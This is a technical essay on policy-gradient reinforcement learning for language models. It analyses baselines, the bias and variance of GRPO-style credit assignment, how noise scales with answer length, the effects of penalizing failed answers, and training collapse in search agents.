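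The theorem also describes the gradient estimate, but the optimizer may transform that estimate before changing the parameters. Chen and colleagues, for instance, cap the size of the gradient and use Adam, an optimizer that rescales each parameter's update using its recent gradients. Averaging the transformed estimates may not give the same result as transforming their average. Williams's theorem allows a different learning rate for each parameter, as long as the rates do not depend on the sample. The average update may then differ in direction from the gradient, but the inner product of the two is never negative.

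### Does a prompt-level baseline ignore the prefix?

A common objection is that sequence-level policy gradients seem to credit or blame a late step for everything that came before it. The baseline is usually an estimate of the success rate from the prompt, not from the step's own prefix, and by the middle of a solution the model's chances may be much better or much worse than they were at the start.

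Mishra and colleagues turn this objection into an equation. They consider a task with several stages, each with its own reward $r_h$, and compare the average weight that GRPO gives to an action at stage $h$ with the true advantage. They call the difference a bias:

$$\text{Bias}_h=\sum_{h'=1}^{h-1}r_{h'}+V(s_h)-V(s_0)$$

The sum contains the rewards received before stage $h$, and the rest is the change in value between the prompt $s_0$ and the current prefix $s_h$. Mishra and colleagues conclude that GRPO is exact for single-turn answers but has a bias that grows with the number of stages in multi-turn tasks.

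The algebra is right, but the difference does not bias the gradient. By the time the model chooses an action at stage $h$, the earlier rewards are fixed, and so are $V(s_h)$ and $V(s_0)$. The whole expression is the same number for every action available at that prefix. Multiplying it by the score function and averaging over the actions therefore gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s_h)}\left[\text{Bias}_h\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s_h)\right]=\text{Bias}_h\sum_a\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(a\mid s_h)=0$$

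Mishra and colleagues prove this general fact earlier in the same paper, where they introduce state-dependent baselines. The remaining difference is noise.

The distinction between single-turn and multi-turn tasks is also unfounded, because the value of the prefix changes from token to token even within a single answer. The equation gives zero for a single turn only because it treats the whole answer as one action. If the difference were a bias in the gradient, ordinary single-turn training would have it too.

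Extending the running example shows the cancellation. Suppose that after either opening, the model checks its algebra half the time. Checking raises the success rate after both openings, and the rates below average to the earlier figures of 40% after G and 10% after B. The baseline is still 0.25.

| Opening | Next step | Success rate | Average weight | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | Check | 0.5 | +0.25 | +0.10 |
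| G | Skip | 0.3 | +0.05 | −0.10 |
| B | Check | 0.2 | −0.05 | +0.10 |
| B | Skip | 0.0 | −0.25 | −0.10 |

Checking after B is a helpful step, yet its average weight is negative. More data would not make this number positive, only measure it more precisely. Looked at alone, it seems to be just the systematic penalty on good steps that critics describe. But skipping the check after B has an even lower average weight, and every penalty on skipping raises the logit of checking. Once the model has reached this prefix, the average gradient on the logit of checking is

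$$0.5\times(-0.05)\times0.5+0.5\times(-0.25)\times(-0.5)=+0.05$$

A baseline of 0.1, the true value of the prefix after B, would give average weights of $+0.10$ and $-0.10$, and again a gradient of $+0.05$. After G, judging the update by the sign of the average weight leads to the opposite mistake. Skipping the check has a positive average weight, but its logit falls because checking has a larger one.

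Sutton and colleagues note that the choice of baseline can still substantially change the variance, and recommend setting it as close as possible to the value of the state. Li and colleagues instead derive a baseline that varies with the position in the answer, so different tokens of the same answer have different weights. Their ideal baseline depends only on the prompt, the position and averages over the policy, so it leaves the expected credit of every step unchanged, even though the different weights make the method look as if it assigns credit within the answer.

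### A biased advantage estimate and a biased gradient

The disagreement with Mishra and colleagues comes from using one word for two errors. As an estimate of the advantage of a single step, $R-b$ is biased whenever $b$ differs from the value of the prefix. As a weight in the policy gradient, it is unbiased. To see when an error in the first sense causes one in the second, let $e(s,a)$ be the average error in the advantage estimate for step $a$ at prefix $s$. The bias in the gradient is

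$$\sum_s d(s)\sum_a e(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$$

The inner sum is zero if the error is the same for every step at a prefix, but generally not if the error differs between steps. Sutton and colleagues use this fact to show that, under certain conditions, a learned function can replace $Q$ without changing the gradient. They observe that such a function must have the right relative values for the actions in each state, but that its absolute level does not matter.

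This explains why a critic's value predictions can be harmless in one role and harmful in another. Shen and colleagues describe a simple way to estimate the advantage with a critic $V_\phi$, which is to subtract its prediction before a step from its prediction after the step. With no reward until the end, the estimate for any step but the last is

$$\delta=V_\phi(sa)-V_\phi(s)$$

Suppose the critic in the running example predicts 0.45 for the prompt, where the true value is 0.25. The estimates for G and B both fall by 0.2, and the average gradient stays the same. Now suppose the critic is right about the prompt but predicts 0.5 after B, where the true value is 0.1. The estimate for B becomes $0.5-0.25=+0.25$, while the estimate for G is still $+0.15$. The average gradient on G's logit changes from $+0.075$ to $-0.025$, so training now favours the worse opening.

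A critic's prediction can also enter the weight as a baseline, $R-V_\phi(s)$. Even a badly wrong prediction does not bias the gradient when used this way, though it can when it replaces the reward.

A biased advantage estimate does mislead anyone who uses it to judge individual steps. Ranking the steps in the last table by average weight would put skipping the check after G, at $+0.05$, above checking after B, at $-0.05$, although skipping there lowers the chance of success and checking raises it. To collect good steps for a training set, or to find the step at which an attempt went wrong, a developer would first have to subtract the value of each prefix. The equation of Mishra and colleagues gives the right correction for that purpose.

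## How large the noise is and what it costs

An unbiased weight can still be far from the advantage in a single attempt. In the running example, the weight on opening G averages $0.15$, but its standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.4\times0.6}\approx0.49$, more than three times as large. *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise treats the penalties on correct tokens in failed answers as high-variance.

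The average over $n$ visits to G has a standard error of $0.49/\sqrt n$. For that average to stand two standard errors above zero, $n$ must satisfy

$$n\ge\frac{4\times0.24}{0.15^2}\approx43$$

After 43 visits, the average has the wrong sign only about 2% of the time. The model picks G in half of its attempts, so 43 visits take about 86 attempts. The update to G's logit becomes reliable sooner, because attempts that begin with B move it too. The push per attempt averages $0.075$ with a standard deviation of about $0.20$, and 35% of attempts push the logit the wrong way. After about 30 attempts, the average push is about two standard errors above zero.

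Most of this noise comes from what the model writes after the opening. *AdaStep* (2026), which proposes a way to weight the steps of tool-using agents, splits the variance of the reward at a prefix into a part due to the next step and a part due to the continuation:

$$\text{Var}(R\mid s)=\mathbb{E}_a\left[A(s,a)^2\right]+\mathbb{E}_a\left[\text{Var}(R\mid s,a)\right]$$

At the start of the example, this becomes $0.1875=0.0225+0.165$. The choice of opening accounts for 12% of the variance in the outcome, and everything after it accounts for the other 88%.

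### How much a typical step can matter

Applying the same split to every step limits how large the advantages in a long answer can be. Before the end token, $Q(s_t,y_t)$ is simply the value of the next prefix, so the advantage of a token is the change in the model's prospects when it writes that token: $A(s_t,y_t)=V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)$. At the end token, $Q$ is the reward itself. Adding up the changes cancels every intermediate value:

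$$R-V(s_1)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}A(s_t,y_t)$$

The left-hand side is the weight that REINFORCE gives the whole answer when the baseline equals the value of the prompt. Every token therefore receives the sum of all the advantages in the answer, including its own.

The terms of this sum are uncorrelated. Take two steps $i<j$. By the time the model chooses token $j$, the advantage of token $i$ is fixed, and the advantage of token $j$ averages to zero over the available choices. The product of the two therefore also averages to zero. Squaring both sides and averaging leaves only the squared terms:

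$$\text{Var}(R)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}\left[A(s_t,y_t)^2\right]$$

*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this a standard decomposition into martingale differences, quantities that average to zero given everything that came before. *The Variance of Thought* (2026) reaches the same sum by splitting the variance one step at a time. Both add a second sum for randomness in the environment. This second sum is zero for plain text, where the chosen token determines the next prefix, but not for a model that calls tools. *Skill or Luck?* (2024) divides a return into its average, the effect of the agent's actions (skill) and the effect of chance events outside the agent (luck). When a model calls tools, its own steps together account for only the part of the variance that isn't due to luck.

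If every answer has $T$ steps, the average squared advantage is $\text{Var}(R)/T$. For a prompt that the model solves half the time, $\text{Var}(R)=0.25$, so with 10,000 tokens the average squared advantage is $0.000025$. Its square root is $0.005$, so a typical token changes the chance of success by half a percentage point. The weight on that token is $+0.5$ or $-0.5$, which is a hundred times as large.

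The figure changes if only a few steps matter. Tokens that the model was nearly certain to write have advantages close to zero, so the other steps must account for nearly all the variance. Zhang gives this as the reason whole-answer credit works reasonably well for single-turn reasoning, where critical decisions are few compared with the number of tokens, but does not measure how few. The next table assumes a 50% success rate and a given number of steps that share the variance equally. The last column shows how many times such a step must occur, in comparable prefixes, before its average weight is two standard errors from zero.

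| Steps that matter | Root-mean-square advantage | Visits needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.158 | 36 |
| 100 | 0.050 | 396 |
| 1,000 | 0.016 | about 4,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | about 40,000 |

The number of visits is roughly four times the number of steps that matter. By this measure, a 10,000-token answer with only ten steps that matter is no harder to learn from than a ten-token answer in which every step matters.

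### Linear or quadratic growth with length

Sources disagree about how the noise grows with length. Jang said on the podcast that variance grows quadratically with the length of the answer, but his May 2026 erratum restricts this to the worst case. The gradient estimate is a sum of $T$ terms, one per token, so its variance contains $T$ variances and $T(T-1)/2$ pairwise covariances. If every pair of tokens has a positive covariance of similar size, the covariances dominate and the variance grows as $T^2$. According to Zhang, the variance instead grows in proportion to $T$.

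For a single final reward, the growth is at most linear under mild conditions. Write $S_t$ for the score function of token $t$ and $w=R-b$ for the weight. The argument that made the advantages uncorrelated applies to the score functions as well, since each of them averages to zero given its prefix. Hence

$$\mathbb{E}\left\lVert\sum_{t=1}^{T}S_t\right\rVert^2=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}\lVert S_t\rVert^2$$

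If the reward and the baseline both lie between 0 and 1, $w^2$ is never more than 1, so

$$\text{variance}\le\mathbb{E}\left[w^2\left\lVert\sum_{t=1}^{T}S_t\right\rVert^2\right]\le\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}\lVert S_t\rVert^2$$

The right-hand side grows in proportion to $T$ as long as a typical token's score function does not get larger in longer answers. Individual pairs of tokens can still have positive covariances, but the covariances cannot all be large enough to produce Jang's worst case.

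Quadratic growth requires a different setting, such as one with a reward at every token. If those rewards vary independently, the variance of their total grows with $T$, and multiplying $T$ score functions by that total makes the noise grow as $T^2$. Counting only the rewards from each token onward roughly halves the noise, as Li and colleagues point out, but the growth is still quadratic. Quadratic growth can also come from training on a different policy's answers without correcting for the difference. The score functions then no longer average to zero, and their averages can add up in the same direction along the answer.

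*VL Norm* (He, Luo and colleagues, 2025) measured the growth on real gradients, using 128 answers that Qwen2.5-7B wrote to one mathematics question. It computed each answer's gradient for the attention projections in the last layer. The squared distance of an answer's gradient from the mean of all 128 rose roughly in proportion to the answer's length. The paper's derivation of this result drops the covariances without justification, but the argument above shows why that matters little here.

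However, length is only a rough guide to the noise. Li and colleagues estimated the squared size of the summed score function for many answers and found that it varied widely among answers of equal length. Within a group of answers to one prompt, longer answers tended to have smaller values. Their estimate uses token probabilities rather than actual gradients, so the two results are not directly comparable. Both are compatible with the bound, which depends on both the number of tokens and how uncertain the model was at each one.

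Zhang also claims that with 100 turns and a binary reward, the signal-to-noise ratio per action is roughly 100 times worse than with a single turn. He does not derive this number, which depends on how the ratio is defined. If all turns matter equally, the average squared advantage of a turn falls by a factor of 100, while the noise in its weight stays about the same. The ratio of squared advantage to noise variance is then 100 times worse, and 100 times as many samples are needed. The ratio of the advantage to the noise's standard deviation is only 10 times worse. If 5 of the 100 turns account for all the variance, the two ratios for those turns are 5 times and about 2.2 times worse.

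### The price of noise in one update

Noise slows learning even when the average direction is right, because a long step in a noisy direction can do more harm than good. Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, cite a standard bound from optimization theory. Let $m=\lVert\nabla_\theta J\rVert^2$ be the squared size of the true gradient, $v$ the variance of an unbiased estimate, $\eta$ the learning rate, and $L$ a limit on how quickly the gradient changes as the parameters move. The expected gain in $J$ from one update is then at least

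$$\left(\eta-\frac{L\eta^2}{2}\right)m-\frac{L\eta^2}{2}\,v$$

The benefit grows with $\eta$ but the damage from noise grows with $\eta^2$, so a noisier estimate needs smaller steps. With the best $\eta$, the guaranteed gain is $m^2/(2L(m+v))$, which is a fraction $m/(m+v)$ of the guaranteed gain with an exact gradient. For G's logit in the running example, this fraction is 12% with one attempt per update. Averaging attempts divides $v$ by their number, which raises the fraction to 52% with 8 attempts and 90% with 64.

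*On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025), a token-level analysis of training on automatically checked answers, likewise finds that the usable step size depends on answer length.

Experiments by Li and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that noise matters in practice, because they changed only the baseline in the training recipe. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base to solve mathematics problems in a single answer, and Qwen2.5-7B to solve them with up to five turns of Python. Each group contained 16 answers of up to 8,192 tokens each, and every update used fresh samples from the current model. Their optimal token baseline is a weighted average of the group's rewards. At each token position, it gives more weight to answers in which the model has been less certain of its tokens up to that point.

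With the usual group-mean baselines, the estimated variance of the gradient rose sharply during training, the size of the gradient jumped, and the model's scores collapsed. When the model used tools, most of the competing methods collapsed within about 100 updates. The optimal token baseline kept the variance low and training stable, and it reached higher peak scores, shown here as percentages on two sets of competition problems.

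| Setting | Baseline | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | GRPO | 31.35 | 25.31 |
| Single answer | Optimal token baseline | 37.29 | 30.31 |
| With Python | GRPO | 27.60 | 18.54 |
| With Python | Optimal token baseline | 41.46 | 28.13 |

With the new baseline, groups of 4 answers performed about as well as groups of 32, and training used 66% fewer tokens in the single-answer setting and 68% fewer with tools. A better baseline could not have helped this much if a wrong average direction were the only problem with whole-answer credit.

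The comparison does not isolate noise perfectly. The software that generated the answers and the software that trained the model computed slightly different probabilities. This mismatch introduces bias, and it grew in the runs that collapsed. Standard corrections for it helped in the single-answer setting but not reliably with tools. Li and colleagues conclude from this that variance also contributed to the collapses.

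Their variance estimate adds up one term per token, so it cannot show whether the gradients of different tokens reinforce one another. To derive their baseline, they assume that gradients at different positions point in similar directions. This cannot be true on average over the model's own answers, because the inner product of the score functions at two different positions averages to zero. A variant that ignored earlier tokens did worse in training, which supports their weighting but does not measure the correlation they assumed.

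Long tasks can also fail because success is rare. In *Target Policy Optimization*, Kaddour (2026) trained a small transformer to reverse strings made from two symbols, rewarding it only when the whole string was right. With eight answers per prompt, GRPO's final error rate rose from 14.5% for strings of length 7 to 50.4% for length 10. Kaddour attributes the difficulty to sparse outcomes rather than gradient variance. A model that guesses at random reverses a string of length 7 once in 128 attempts, so about 6% of groups of eight contain a success. For length 10, it succeeds once in 1,024 attempts, and only about 0.8% of groups contain a success. A group without a success carries no information about which answers were better.

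The two explanations overlap. As success becomes rarer, the variance shrinks, but the squared gradient shrinks faster, so the noise grows relative to the signal. More samples would help with either problem. Using the same samples differently can also help. Kaddour's method, which fits the model to a target distribution over the eight answers, reached an error rate of 7.4% at length 10.

### From one unbiased update to a whole run

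The sample counts above hold only if the noise can average out. After twenty choices between two equally likely options, a given prefix appears about once in a million attempts, so the averaging has to happen across similar prefixes, through the shared parameters. A step that helps only in rare circumstances benefits much less from this averaging, and its probability may depend mostly on chance and on updates from other prefixes.

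Chance also affects which attempts the model makes next. Suppose an unlucky series of updates in the running example reduces the probability of G from 50% to 1%. The advantage of G is now larger, but the model rarely samples it. The average push on G's logit falls from $0.075$ to about $0.003$, and the number of attempts needed for two standard errors rises from 30 to about 1,460. Each update is still unbiased at the current parameters, but the effect of the early bad luck persists because it changed the policy that generates the data.

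Chung and colleagues studied this feedback in *bandits*, problems in which the learner makes one choice and receives a reward. They call an update *committal* if it makes the sampled action more likely regardless of that action's quality, as updates with Williams's baseline of 0 do. They ran 100 learners for 200 steps at each of three learning rates, with two actions, fixed rewards of 1 and 0, and a baseline of $-1$. The share of learners that settled on the worse action rose with the learning rate, from 5% to 14% to 22%.

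The outcome of learning depends on more than the variance of the gradient. The variance is a quadratic function of the baseline, so baselines equally far above and below the minimum-variance value give equally noisy gradients. Chung and colleagues compared two such baselines on a problem with three actions worth 1, 0.7 and 0. With the lower baseline, learners committed quickly, and some settled on the action worth 0.7. With the higher one, all 15 learners found the best action. Some learners also failed to find it with the minimum-variance baseline, which can fall below 0.7. When it does, sampling the action worth 0.7 makes that action more likely. A baseline between 0.7 and 1 has higher variance, but every update favours the best action.

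These theorems concern *natural* policy gradient, which rescales the gradient to account for how strongly each parameter affects the policy. In a bandit, it divides the update for a sampled action by that action's probability, so sampling a rare action causes a very large step. For the ordinary policy gradient, Chung and colleagues prove that the learner in the two-action problem converges in probability to the better action, though in their experiments it could stay near the worse one for a long time. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) shows that a baseline equal to the state's value is enough for natural policy gradient to reach the best policy in bandits with fixed rewards, and suggests that baselines may help more by reducing committal behaviour than by reducing variance. Language-model training usually uses a baseline near the success rate, which is much less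 committal than a baseline of $-1$.

The two-action experiment also shows why unbiased updates do not make the final policy right on average. Chung and colleagues note that the learners converge to the best policy in expectation, yet a fraction of runs never do. The expectation here is the average of the parameters across runs, and in most runs the parameters keep growing in the right direction. But a policy's success rate cannot exceed 1, however large its parameters grow, so the runs that do well cannot make up for the ones that get stuck. If 22% of learners end on an action with reward 0 and the rest on one with reward 1, their average reward is 0.78.

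Rescaling can even turn noise into bias within a single update. Adam makes the steps from large and small gradients more similar in length, and an extreme version would keep only each gradient's direction. Suppose the model in the running example now picks G 90% of the time. Its success rate is 0.37. With that rate as the baseline, single attempts change G's logit as follows.

| First step | Outcome | Share of attempts | Push on G's logit | Direction only |
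|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | Success | 0.36 | +0.063 | +1 |
| G | Failure | 0.54 | −0.037 | −1 |
| B | Success | 0.01 | −0.567 | −1 |
| B | Failure | 0.09 | +0.333 | +1 |
| Average | | | +0.027 | −0.10 |

The ordinary update raises the probability of the good step G on average, but the direction-only update lowers it, because most attempts contain G and fail, and each of them now counts as much as a rare but informative attempt with B. Collecting more single-attempt updates would not change that.

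Averaging the attempts before rescaling them helps. With a few hundred attempts in each batch, the batch gradient for G almost always has the right sign, and keeping only its direction does little harm. The remaining noise becomes a problem again when the true gradient is small compared with it. Kaddour tested steps of fixed length in a bandit with 100 actions, one of them correct, and 100 samples per update. Ordinary policy gradient and GRPO stopped improving at a higher error than two competing methods, and GRPO's direction drifted further from the true gradient as the policy became more certain. In a second bandit problem, which used exact gradients instead of samples, all the methods he tested eventually converged.

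## What training on failed answers does to correct ones

The calculations so far covered one choice at one prefix. But a network uses the same parameters for every prefix, so penalizing a token in a failed answer also changes the probabilities of tokens in other answers, including correct ones. In some experiments, this side effect limited how much training raised the probability of correct answers, but in others, training on failures alone improved the model.

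### How a penalty reaches other answers

A language model turns each prefix $s$ into a list of numbers $h_s$, called its *hidden state*, and multiplies it by a matrix $W$ to get the logits. The matrix is the same for every prefix. Suppose an update with weight $w$ acts on token $a'$ at prefix $s'$. Counting only the change to $W$, the log-probability of token $a$ at another prefix $s$ changes by about

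$$\Delta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)=\eta\,w\,\langle h_s,h_{s'}\rangle\,\langle e_a-\pi_s,\;e_{a'}-\pi_{s'}\rangle$$

Angle brackets denote inner products, $\pi_s$ is the list of token probabilities at $s$, and $e_a$ is a list with 1 for token $a$ and 0 elsewhere. The first inner product is large when the model represents the two prefixes similarly. The second is usually positive when the two tokens are the same.

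Suppose a correct answer and a wrong one contain similar prefixes, with $\langle h_s,h_{s'}\rangle=1$, and after either prefix the model continues with "odd" 60% of the time and "even" 40% of the time. The correct answer continues with "odd". If the wrong answer does too, a penalty of $-0.25$ on that token lowers the log-probability of "odd" in the correct answer by $0.08\,\eta$. If the wrong answer continues with "even", the same penalty raises the log-probability of "odd" in the correct answer by $0.12\,\eta$. When failure is equally likely after either word, the average change, weighted by how often the model samples each word, is $(-0.6\times0.08+0.4\times0.12)\,\eta=0$.

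### Lazy likelihood displacement

Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, measured this drag under GRPO. They say that *lazy likelihood displacement* occurs for a correct answer $y^+$ to question $x$ if training leaves

$$\ln\pi_{\text{after}}(y^+\mid x)<\ln\pi_{\text{before}}(y^+\mid x)+\epsilon$$

for a small $\epsilon\ge0$. The definition covers answers whose likelihood falls and also answers whose likelihood barely rises.

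The researchers tested three models with 0.5 or 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics questions. For each question, they sampled eight answers and kept the question only if some were right and some wrong. They applied a single GRPO update, recorded the average change in the log-likelihood of the correct answers, and restored the original parameters before the next question. On many questions, the correct answers became only slightly more likely. With DeepSeek-1.5B, they became less likely on a significant share of questions.

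As a control, they set the weights of all wrong answers to zero. The correct answers then gained much more, several times as much on many of the worst-affected questions. The wrong answers to those questions were often nearly right, or right but in the wrong format. One DeepSeek answer reached the correct result several times but continued with more checks until it hit the length limit.

Their theorem shows that the likelihood of a correct answer grows less, or falls, as a weighted sum over pairs of tokens increases. Each pair contributes the product of the two inner products in the formula above. Pairs with a wrong answer add to the sum, and pairs with a correct answer subtract from it. The proof treats every hidden state as a free parameter and assumes that no two answers begin with the same token, but in one of the paper's examples the right and wrong answers both begin with "To determine".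 The sum still has some predictive value. Of the ten DeepSeek questions with the highest sums, half were among the ten with the smallest likelihood changes, compared with 17.5% for a random ranking.

Deng, Ren and colleagues' remedy applies the same calculation to individual tokens. It scores each token of a wrong answer by how much penalizing that token is estimated to hold down the likelihood of the correct answers, then reduces the penalty on tokens that score above a threshold. In a question about numbers that are both prime and odd, the high-scoring tokens included "prime", "odd" and "intersection", which belong to valid steps. Removing the penalty on such tokens improved the change in the correct answers' likelihood on every question tested, while removing it from the same number of random tokens helped only modestly.

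Full training runs showed smaller gains. The table gives the average score, in percent, on five mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Before training | GRPO | Selective penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | 9.46 | 11.72 | 12.66 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 23.06 | 26.96 | 28.48 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 19.10 | 41.14 | 41.94 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 31.36 | 33.88 | 36.30 |

Some of these gains come from very few problems. The 3B model gained 12.5 points on AMC, a set of competition problems, but its scores fell on two of the other four benchmarks. The results also depend on the strength of the reduction. One of the three settings tried on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored below plain GRPO.

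The control, which did not penalize wrong answers, raised the likelihood of correct answers more than GRPO did in the single-update test, but this did not lead to better learning. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B trained this way averaged 39.84, which is 1.3 points below GRPO.

### What the exact gradient does to correct answers

In the earlier example with three openings, a helpful opening lost probability under the exact gradient because another opening's logit rose faster. A correct answer can lose probability in the same way. Suppose a model can give only three answers to a question, two correct and one wrong, each with its own logit. The table shows the effect of a small step along the exact gradient, in units of the learning rate.

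| Answer | Probability | Advantage | Change in logit | Change in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First correct answer | 0.6 | +0.3 | +0.18 | +0.079 |
| Second correct answer | 0.1 | +0.3 | +0.03 | −0.002 |
| Wrong answer | 0.3 | −0.7 | −0.21 | −0.077 |

The success rate rises by 0.077, but the second correct answer loses probability. This can happen because a small enough gradient step is guaranteed to raise the expected reward, but not the probability of every correct answer.

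This argument does not fully cover the measurement by Deng, Ren and colleagues, who averaged over all the correct answers they sampled. Let $\bar S_+$ and $\bar S_-$ be the average score functions of the right and wrong answers in a group. GRPO moves the parameters in the direction $\bar S_+-\bar S_-$, so to first order the average log-likelihood of the right answers changes in proportion to

$$\lVert\bar S_+\rVert^2-\langle\bar S_+,\bar S_-\rangle$$

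As shown earlier, successes and failures contribute equal and opposite parts to the average score function. The expected value of $\bar S_+$ is therefore $\nabla J/J$, and that of $\bar S_-$ is $-\nabla J/(1-J)$. Since the model samples the answers independently, the expected inner product is

$$\mathbb{E}\langle\bar S_+,\bar S_-\rangle=-\frac{\lVert\nabla J\rVert^2}{J(1-J)}\le0$$

With small, plain gradient steps on the model's own samples, penalizing the failed answers to a question raises the average log-likelihood of its correct answers in expectation. If penalties lower that average on most questions, something other than whole-answer credit must contribute.

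An optimizer that rescales the gradient could account for part of the effect. Suppose every step has the same length, and the score functions of the eight answers have equal lengths and are at right angles, so that no answer interferes with another. With seven right answers and one wrong one, adding the penalty divides the right answers' likelihood gain by about 2.8, because most of the step now goes into moving away from the wrong answer. Rescaling alone would not make the gain negative, but it could become negative if the right and wrong answers in a group overlap, or if the step is too long for the first-order calculation to hold.

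Shared text accounts for another part. In GRPO, the weights within a group add up to zero, so an opening that all eight answers share receives no net push. This is appropriate because the opening cannot explain why some answers succeeded and others failed. The control without penalties raises the probability of the shared opening, which makes correct answers more likely, but not relative to wrong ones that begin the same way.

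Wrong answers that are nearly correct can also be useful for the same reason. When a correct and a wrong answer are identical up to some line, their opposite weights cancel on the shared part and act only after the answers diverge. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) cites evidence that nearly correct answers teach a model more than random wrong ones, and trains a second model to produce plausible wrong answers. *ResRL* (2026) instead treats the overlap as a source of conflict, and restricts penalties to directions orthogonal to the representations of correct answers.

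### Collapse in search agents

*On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (Deng, Li et al., 2025) extends the analysis to models that answer questions by searching Wikipedia over several turns. Its theorem treats each turn as a separate answer, conditional on everything before it, and adds up the changes in likelihood over the turns. A correct turn can lose likelihood when wrong attempts have similar hidden states and contain tokens to which the model gave low probability. These tokens have larger score functions, so penalizing them affects the correct turn more.

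Deng, Li and colleagues trained base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 with 3 and 7 billion parameters. Under GRPO, all four collapsed within 300 steps. In the run they examined most closely, the likelihood of correct answers stayed flat while rewards rose, declined slowly from about step 60 to 120, then dropped sharply as the gradient exploded. In single-update tests on the 3B instruction-tuned model at steps 120 to 140, correct answers became less likely on more than half of the questions. The researchers describe a "death spiral", in which lower likelihoods make later penalties more damaging.

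By step 140, about 60% of wrong answers began with a correct search, meaning one that retrieved the same documents as a correct answer's search. Neither this share nor the 44% that Wu, Xie and colleagues found shows that the average update penalizes good searches. If right and wrong answers begin with equally good searches, the expected effect of an update on the first search's likelihood is close to zero. The sharp fall in that likelihood therefore needs another explanation. The theorem does not provide one because it describes a single group of sampled answers rather than the average over groups.

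Their remedy adds a penalty when an update makes a turn less likely and the answer containing that turn has a non-negative weight. The penalty applies only to the tokens whose likelihood fell. In the 3B instruction-tuned model, a penalty strength of 0.2 prevented collapse, while 0.01 only delayed collapse from about step 200 to step 220. The scores below are the average share of exactly matching answers on seven question sets.

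| Model | GRPO | With the added penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Base | 0.312 | 0.440 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 0.336 | 0.441 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 0.350 | 0.480 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.396 | 0.483 |

The 3B base model needed a variant that protects the final answer less, which encouraged it to search more than once. The standard version reached only 0.360. The paper reports a 45.2% improvement for this model, but the scores in the table imply 41%. The 45.2% figure matches a comparison with 0.303, the score of a GRPO run trained on only one of the two datasets.

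The GRPO scores come from the best checkpoint before collapse, so part of the gain may reflect longer training. The remedy stabilizes these runs by preventing drops in likelihood, but it would do so whether the drops came from bias, noise or interference. In Li and colleagues' experiments on mathematics with Python, a less noisy baseline also prevented collapse, and PPO has been more stable than GRPO on search tasks.

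### Training on failures alone

If penalties mainly damaged good steps, a model that learned only from its failures should get worse. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) tested this with Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-4B. The models trained on the 7,500 training problems of MATH, with eight answers sampled per problem. One version of each model learned only from correct answers, with a reward of $+1$, and another learned only from wrong answers, with a reward of $-1$.

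They measured Pass@$k$, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. The table gives Pass@1 before the slash and Pass@256 after it, in percent, for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

| Training | MATH | AIME 2025 | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 / 96.9 | 6.1 / 46.7 | 41.0 / 100.0 |
| PPO | 76.6 / 96.3 | 8.5 / 43.3 | 62.0 / 97.5 |
| GRPO | 76.3 / 95.5 | 10.3 / 50.0 | 61.7 / 97.5 |
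| Successes only | 74.1 / 91.2 | 11.6 / 43.3 | 62.6 / 92.5 |
| Failures only | 75.7 / 96.9 | 10.0 / 53.3 | 60.9 / 100.0 |

With one attempt per problem, the model trained only on failures came close to PPO and GRPO. With 256 attempts, it matched or beat every other version, though its lead over GRPO on AIME 2025 was only one problem out of 30. On Qwen3-4B, training on failures alone raised Pass@1 on MATH to 94.0, compared with 93.9 for GRPO, while training on successes alone did not improve the model.

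Zhu and colleagues attribute the result to the logit changes described earlier. A penalty moves probability to options that the model already rated as fairly likely, and it barely affects tokens whose probability was close to 1. Updates also stop once the model no longer fails. Training on successes instead concentrates probability on the correct answers the model happened to sample.

Training on successes alone maximizes the total probability of correct answers, and training on failures alone minimizes the total probability of wrong answers. These objectives are the same because the two totals add up to 1, although the paper presents them as separate. Training on successes alone corresponds to a baseline of 0 and training on failures alone to a baseline of 1, and both baselines give the same expected gradient at the same parameters.

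The different results must therefore come from noise, from the path that training takes, or from parts of the recipe that break the equality, such as Zhu and colleagues' use of clipping and several updates per batch. The two methods have the same average update but different amounts of noise. If right and wrong answers have score functions of similar size, the mean squared update from one attempt is proportional to the success rate $J$ when only successes count and to $1-J$ when only failures count. By this measure, training on successes is nine times as noisy as training on failures at a 90% success rate. At 10%, training on failures is nine times as noisy.

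This predicts that training on failures works best when the model already does well. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that training on failures alone was effective where the model was already strong, but gave minimal gains on logic tasks where it was weak. *AGPO* (2026) attributes slow improvement in Pass@1 to the lack of a variance-reducing baseline. More exactly, the baseline is 1, which is a poor choice when the success rate is low.

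In *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison on three models with a different mathematics dataset. Training on failures alone improved Qwen2.5-7B-Math, though less than training on both failures and successes. Training on either kind alone made DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B worse. Qwen3-8B-Base made no steady progress when trained on failures and eventually produced garbled text, which Tang and colleagues attribute to training repeatedly moving probability from likely tokens to irrelevant ones. The noise calculation does not by itself explain why the DeepSeek model, which was already good at mathematics, got worse.

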